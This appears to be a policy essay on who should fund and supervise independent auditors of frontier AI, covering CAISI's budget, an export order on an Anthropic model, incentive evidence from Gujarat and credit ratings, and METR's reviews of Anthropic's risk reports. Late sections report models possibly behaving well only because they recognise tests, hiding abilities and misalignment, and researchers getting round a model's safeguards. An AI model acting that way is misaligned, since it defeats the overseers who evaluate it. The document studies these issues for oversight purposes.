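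Pay may also become a bigger obstacle. IFP based its estimate of CAISI's costs on a technical salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale for the Washington area, and said senior researchers would need more. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year.

### Money and legal powers

Ball's example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Since October 2022 it has had to police exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Both parties in Congress support the policy, but when Ball wrote, the bureau was still using outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. He concluded that Congress might underfund an AI regulator even if both parties wanted it to succeed.

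In July 2026 the bureau was requesting $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, according to S&P Global (2026). One Republican at the budget hearing asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

CAISI's budget supports Ball more directly. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spread over two years. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version that would run basic evaluations. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit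 from more resources", as FedScoop reported.

The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. In June the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed $100 million instead, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million a year separately.

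ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. Ball's argument therefore seems to hold for Congress but not for governments in general. An agency could also charge developers fees. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory fund an agency this way, free it from federal pay scales and let it make rules faster, but says that Congress has never given a direct regulator all three.

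An assessor also needs the legal power to see what it is assessing. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page on its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British institute also relies on developers' cooperation.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer has complied with the law, if the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

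The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. A government that cannot hire enough specialists can therefore bring them in for a particular case, and the government, rather than the developer, chooses them. Ball compares private bodies with a central regulator that does everything, but the European system combines public authority with private expertise. Its success will depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff to know when to open an evaluation and what to ask the experts.

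### Secrets and the Fable 5 order

Ball's remaining argument is that developers would trust a neutral private body more than a regulator to pass safety information between them. Developers could learn from each other's safety work, but they risk an antitrust investigation if they exchange information directly, so they need a go-between. They would hesitate to use a regulator because it might use the information against them or let another agency obtain it. Ball gives the example of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that had just announced an information-sharing agreement.

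This is a good reason to keep enforcers out of exchanges between developers, but a weaker one to prefer private assessors, at least under a law like the FRONTIER Act, since the government would receive the verifier's findings too. Meridian may still prefer to open its records to a private firm that passes only a report to the government, but it cannot expect the firm to hide bad findings.

The Commerce Department gave developers a better reason for distrust in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cyber security partners. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers'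 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could write the same code. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirmed.

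The department had improvised by using an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the regulation the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

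Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. The government soon restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Thomas says informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions.

CAISI's role is unclear. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI was responsible for assessment. Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute, says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are accurate, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Neither account establishes what CAISI had told the department before the order, which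 a published assessment would have made clear.

The episode supports Ball's distrust of government discretion. It also justifies developers' fear of sharing secrets, because the same department houses the office that tests models and the bureau that can restrict them. Anthropic still promised afterwards to give the government earlier access to its models and to provide staff to help test them. That cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary, since Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

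The episode is much weaker evidence for private assessors. Private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this did not protect Anthropic. A certificate from a licensed verifier would not have protected it either, unless Congress had also limited the department's power to override the certificate. The government had no published standard for how serious a failure must be before it acts, and no clear procedure for challenging its decision. Congress could create both the standard and the procedure whether an agency or an IVO did the testing. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

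### Can a government that cannot assess developers check verifiers?

Weil accepts that government is badly placed to certify frontier AI, but thinks this creates a problem for IVOs as well. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the government has to catch the lenient ones. That requires enough expertise to question the verifiers' technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that a government able to maintain both would have much less reason to hand verification to private firms.

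American aviation is a test of this objection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs are safe, but it has long delegated much of the detailed checking. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing's own employees were doing much of that checking on the agency's behalf. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change in time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

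In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This supports Weil, because the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer check MCAS. But more expertise alone would not have been enough. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

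The people checking the 737 MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing, whereas an IVO would be a separate organisation, though it might depend on the developer for its income. The FAA also had decades of experience and detailed standards for aircraft, and nothing comparable exists for AI. An IVO should therefore have less reason to hide a fault than a Boeing employee did, but its supervisor would find faults harder to recognise than the FAA did.

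The best reply to Weil is that checking an assessor's work may take fewer experts than doing the work. After the crashes, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself. He was defending delegation, so the figures may be high, but supervising Boeing better would clearly have taken fewer people. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the supervision and authorised money for more specialists.

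An agency that supervises verifiers can save work by repeating only a sample of their assessments, or by testing a verifier's conclusion without repeating the steps that led to it. Sampling works best in a large industry. Suppose that verifiers produce 100 reports a year, that 20 are too lenient, and that repeating an assessment always reveals whether its report was too lenient. If the agency repeats ten assessments chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one lenient report, with a tenth of the work of repeating them all.

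Frontier AI has few developers. Five companies with two reports each would produce ten reports a year. If two of the ten were too lenient, an agency that repeated one assessment at random would have only a 20% chance of catching either of them. To raise the chance to 87%, it would have to repeat six, which is more than half of the verifiers' work.

Testing the verifier's conclusion is more promising. Government testers in Meridian's country do this by attacking models that a verifier has passed. One successful attack proves the verifier wrong, however long its report is. Failed attacks prove much less, because the testers may have missed one that others will find. This method works for model evaluations but not for an adequacy assessment. No quick experiment can show that a verifier was wrong to decide that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the supervisor would have to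 follow the whole argument and form its own view.

Weil overstates the point when he suggests that a government able to police verifiers would hardly need them. A team of 30 good testers might expose a careless verifier and still be far too small to audit every developer. But Weil also says that the supervisor must be independent, and a small team doesn't solve that problem. An administration can dismiss its head as easily as the head of a large one. Judging by its 2026 record, CAISI lacks the money to assess developers itself and the independence to check verifiers reliably.

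### Evaluation by public-interest institutions

Some specialists would give the work neither to a government agency nor to firms that compete for developers' business. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, propose that institutions with a record of serving the public interest carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified national-security work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that specialises in civil and political rights. The two could coordinate evaluators who already work in governments, universities and nonprofits. (Vinh Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.)

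They were responding to plans for an industry-funded regulator modelled on the one that oversees American securities brokers. They would separate three jobs that such a body might combine. People without industry funding would define what counts as safe and adequately tested. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results could be compared. The public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. A small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies would pass on threat information to improve the tests but not write them.

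Nguyen and colleagues also try to protect evaluators from developers who dislike their findings. Developers now decide for each release whether to give an evaluator access, which comes under a confidentiality agreement. Under the proposal, a developer would commit to several years of funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally, and could not quietly withdraw either. An institution that criticised Meridian's spring model would still have the money and the right to test its autumn model.

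This would reduce the leniency that worries Weil, because the evaluators would not be competing for clients. The government would have less to police, so it could manage with a smaller staff. But Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and that people who can do it properly are the field's scarcest resource. RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology would have to recruit from the same small pool as CAISI and compete with the same companies for staff. The government would still need its own experts to notice if the evaluations were poor, and it would then have no rival verifiers to turn to.

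## Who pays the auditors, and does it make them lenient?

Auditors of frontier AI need staff whom developers also want to hire, so somebody has to pay those staff well. In most IVO schemes, the developer picks and pays its own auditor. A law could instead require every developer to pay a levy into a pool, and an independent body would assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from the pool. Taxpayers could also fund the work through an agency's budget, and philanthropists already fund some of it.

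| Who pays | Budget | Expertise | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which picks its auditor | Grows with the industry | Can match developers' salaries, and the developer can pick a specialist | Fast, since work starts when two parties sign | Weak, since a strict auditor can lose the client |
| All developers, through a levy and a pool | Grows with the industry if the levy is a share of revenue | Can match developers' salaries, but a random draw may pick the wrong specialist | Slow to set up because it needs a law, quicker afterwards | Strong against one developer, weaker against all of them together |
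| Taxpayers | Depends on legislators every year | Government pay scales limit it | Depends on budgets and hiring rules | Strong against developers, weak against politicians |
| Philanthropists | Depends on a small number of donors | Can pay well while donations last | Fast if the money is already in the bank | No fees at stake, but donors may have interests of their own |

### The case for industry money

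The best argument for charging the industry is the cost of staff. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a team of 30 would cost $30 million a year, three times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could pay for that team with 0.15% of its revenue.

Donations are a less reliable source of funding. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes with developers for researchers and that fundraising limits how many it can recruit. After 18 months in operation, Apollo Research (2024), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising.

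Unlike CAISI's budget, industry funding doesn't need a yearly vote. Fees rise with the number of models that need assessing, and a levy on revenue would rise with the size of the industry. Once developers' combined revenue reached $84 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise the $84 million that IFP thought CAISI needed.

Fairness is another reason for developers to pay. Frontier developers create the risk and earn the profits, so it is reasonable to treat audits as part of the cost of making their models. If taxpayers or donors pay, the developer gets a free service that may help it sell its product. Fees that reflect the work involved would also give developers a reason to keep good records and build systems that outsiders can examine, because harder audits would cost more.

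Developers can pay for audits without choosing their auditors. A levy on them would fund the same salaries and also avoid a yearly vote on funding. Choosing is mainly a convenience for the developer. It can pick the firm that knows its kind of system best, agree a start date that suits its release schedule, and dismiss a firm for slow or sloppy work, but it can just as easily dismiss one for careful work.

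Weil accepts that fear of a damaged reputation or a lost licence gives auditors some reason to be rigorous, but expects developers' preference for lenient auditors to outweigh it. One reason is that buyers are unlikely to pay more for a model that a strict auditor has passed, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

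A levy would still let developers put pressure on the body running the pool. If one developer paid 40% of the levy, the body would have to listen to that developer's complaints, and if five developers complained together about a strict auditor, they would be even harder to ignore. Legislators could reduce this pressure by fixing the rate in statute and keeping developers off the body that assigns auditors.

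### When leniency pays

Let F be the profit from future work that an auditor expects to keep by going easy on a client. Let q be the chance that someone catches it, and L the value of the licence and reputation that it would then lose. Leniency pays when

F > q × L

Critics of credit-rating agencies make much the same argument. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), they think that payment by clients distorts ratings when neither loss of reputation nor regulatory penalties effectively deter the agencies.

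Suppose Meridian's verifier makes a profit of $4 million a year from Meridian and hopes to keep the contract for another three years. A harsh report would raise the chance that Meridian leaves by 50 percentage points. F is therefore half of $12 million, or $6 million. The verifier has many other clients, so its licence and reputation are worth $40 million, and there is a 10% chance that the government exposes a lenient report and revokes the licence. The expected loss is $4 million, so the verifier gains by being lenient. (All these figures are invented.)

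Random assignment lowers F. If an outside body chooses Meridian's auditor without looking at past reports, a harsh report loses the verifier no future work, and F falls close to zero. A flat fee set in advance also lowers F, because Meridian can't offer more for a kinder report. If that fee is generous, it also raises L, because losing its licence would cost the verifier more. Re-checks raise q, the chance of being caught. If they doubled it to 20%, the expected loss would be $8 million, and the verifier would be better off reporting honestly even if Meridian could still dismiss it.

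The position is much worse for a verifier with only one client. Its licence is then worth only the $12 million it expects to earn from Meridian, plus whatever its reputation might bring in elsewhere. If that is nothing, leniency pays whenever

$6 million > q × $12 million

which means whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. A verifier in that position has to weigh the risk of losing everything by being caught against the risk of losing everything by annoying Meridian, and it will be lenient unless the first risk is larger. Few governments could catch half of all lenient reports. With only a handful of frontier developers to share between them, several competing verifiers would each be fairly close to this position.

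### The Gujarat trial

The best test of these reforms is a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all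 the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
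- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of the plants had readings just below it. The re-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

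The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better firms joining the scheme. Some misreporting remained, however. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the re-checks.

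Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, except on plants far over the limit. A better auditor changed a plant's behaviour only where the government was willing to act on the report, and the same would presumably be true of Meridian. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive.

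The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors would take a higher fee without doing better audits. Re-checks deter little while plants can still hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

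Random assignment should work even in a market with few clients, because it breaks the link between an auditor's report and its next fee. If three verifiers were licensed to audit Meridian, each would have a one in three chance of being assigned to it next time, whatever its last report had concluded. But AI verifiers are not interchangeable in the way that Gujarat's auditors were. One may specialise in biological risks and another in cyber security, and any of them would need time to learn how Meridian works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books first. That seems sensible for frontier AI, although a longer assignment gives the verifier's staff more time to make friends at Meridian or start hoping for a job there.

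Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI auditing. An engineering college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with the legal limit. Some model evaluations come close to this, but an adequacy assessment depends on judgement. Paying auditors according to how closely they agreed with a second opinion might just teach them to predict it.

The trial is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Its evidence on the central pool is the weakest, because the money came from funds the researchers had raised, not from a levy on the plants. The trial therefore did not test whether an industry that paid for the pool would try to control it.

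Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may be more honest when there are few of them, even if their clients hire them directly, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. They add that recent American experience shows that reputation is not enough without supervision.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

They had credit-rating agencies partly in mind, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. These agencies once earned their money from investors who wanted the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

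*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

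The rise in S&P's ratings after it began charging issuers was real but small, and leniency may not have been the cause. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, after they started to charge issuers. S&P's ratings may therefore have gone up because they were better informed. Fees from issuers might have paid for more analysis, as supporters of industry funding hope they would in AI. Both explanations could be partly right, since a better-funded agency can know more about its clients and still be more lenient with the most valuable ones.

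Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutral ratings either. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investor-paid ratings can lean towards whatever suits clients' existing investments, though less so when a company has sophisticated investors. An auditor that depends on taxpayers or donors might similarly lean towards what politicians or donors want to hear.

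*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, puts more blame on regulators' use of ratings than on who pays for them. Investors will ignore a rating that nobody trusts, but if the law rewards a good rating, it is valuable even if nobody trusts it. The same problem could arise in IVO schemes that offer legal protection. A developer needs a verifier its customers trust if it wants a certificate to reassure them, but any verifier that still has its licence will do if it wants a safe harbour.

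Evidence from bond ratings probably understates the danger of lenient auditing in frontier AI. A rating agency has so many clients that losing an ordinary company does it little harm, whereas a verifier might get half its income from Meridian. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a larger gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bonds also default often enough to expose a bad rating agency eventually. If catastrophes from AI stay rare, a lenient verifier could keep a good reputation for years.

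### How today's evaluators earn their money

METR and Apollo Research both evaluate models for the leading developers, but they have made opposite decisions about payment.

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount by advising the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, in significant amounts, for both evaluations and its own research. Barnes had earlier said that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at one's direction. Donors' money has not condemned it to government-style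 pay, since METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. (Base salaries do not include shares, which can be worth a great deal at a successful developer.)

Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that evaluation should come to resemble larger, established industries. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest ways of buying a result, but a developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can still decline to hire it again.

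Apollo has also received philanthropic money, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it doubted that a nonprofit could keep up with the fast-growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell safety tools, starting with software that monitors AI agents. To protect its purpose, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its funders, and it will reserve a second if the board grows to six.

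Apollo intends its sales team to sell software first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, some of which it may also evaluate. A developer could then reward a lenient evaluation by buying software. American law already limits the other services that financial auditors and rating agencies can sell to their clients for the same reason. Apollo's 2025 rules exclude side grants and side investments but don't mention side sales.

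OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on results. But assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, even if they decline payment. The company says this review is meant to protect secrets and ensure accuracy.

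### The dispute over evaluators' ties

In 2026 critics began to question evaluators' personal ties and donors as well as their fees. METR had investigated a security breach in July involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies.

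Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He argued that many of them had grown with the movement's funding and that people moved freely between evaluators, funders and developers. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

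These complaints suggest different biases. A friend or spouse at OpenAI might make an evaluator too kind to OpenAI. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an evaluator who finds danger, which is a bias but not leniency. Both concerns apply when a donor who worries about AI also owns part of an AI company. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, does not require evaluators to disclose such stakes. He also wrote that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers.

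The job offers matter because they bring F back into the calculation for an evaluator that charges nothing. Meridian cannot threaten to withhold a fee from a charity, but it can hint to a member of the charity's staff that a well-paid job is available, or leave the charity out of its next evaluation. Assigning organisations at random would not prevent the hints about jobs. A rule that evaluators could not join a company for a year or two after assessing it would help more, though it would also make evaluation a less attractive career.

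AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. The point about expertise is fair, but accountants face a similar problem and have stricter rules. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Recusing staff from audits of companies where they have close ties would be a reasonable next step, and would exclude far fewer experts than banning everyone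 with a friend in the industry.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges made a more basic objection, that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR had whenever it liked. OpenAI made a similar promise, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. METR takes no fees and Apollo does, but both depend on OpenAI for access. Changing who pays would not end that dependence, because only a law could give auditors a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

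## What can outside auditors find out about a frontier developer today?

Outside auditors can already find gaps in a developer's safety arguments, reconstruct what its models did during an incident and read evidence that the company keeps from the public. They cannot yet show that a frontier model is safe, or be sure that the developer has not misled them. Nearly all work with whatever access the developer chooses to give. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes a scale that ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

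### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This goes further than a compliance audit, which Meridian could pass by following its own framework even if it did less than its competitors.

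The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from limited to very high confidence. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Auditors assume less at each of the two higher levels, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

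Suppose Meridian says that it monitors an unreleased model for misbehaviour whenever its staff use it. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model and read Meridian's description of the monitoring. An AAL-2 auditor would also want internal records and interviews with the people who handle the alerts. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be confident that Meridian had not edited the records or hidden an unmonitored second copy of the model.

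Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say that the most rigorous audits as of January 2026 reached AAL-1, and that most outside assessments used only public information and products. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so Meridian could not buy an audit that ruled out determined deception. They urge developers, governments and philanthropists to fund the research and early trials needed to make these higher levels possible.

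Auditors need more access at higher levels. Besides internal documents and staff interviews, they may need access to the model's internals, details of its training and records of how the company uses its computing power. If material is too sensitive to hand over, an AI system might summarise or analyse it for the auditor, who would then have to trust that system too.

Some parts of a company also need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They suggest continuous automated checks for things that change daily, such as a model's settings. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true.

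The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage and four of the co-authors work, promotes this standard. Other co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models, so some of the people who might sell or perform these audits helped to define them. They know from experience what access auditors lack, but they also have an interest in a standard that requires a lot of auditing. The paper proposes that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, hold auditors to account.

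### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports that estimate the risk of its models causing a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes its longest argument to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the company now rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The new estimate covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including one it had no plans to release.

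Anthropic supported the estimate with several claims, including that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder misalignment. The report also included a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

METR published a more independent opinion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

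Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

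This is much weaker reassurance than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, the reassurance lasts only until a successor gains that ability, and developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. A verifier that passed Meridian's spring model on these grounds would have to assess the autumn one from scratch.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they had not inspected the monitoring itself, so they could find only the weaknesses that Anthropic had written down.

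In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on AI that automates AI research, in Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion. Both times, Anthropic prepared changes, which METR also reviewed. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a developer's reasoning without legal power, at least when the developer is willing to listen.

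### More access, more secrets

On 5 November METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and the private version of its risk report. By the standard of *Frontier AI Auditing*, this assessment appears closer to AAL-2 than the October review was, although it covered one subject and not the whole company.

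METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for this type of risk. METR made no stronger claim about the threshold, even though it had far more evidence than in October.

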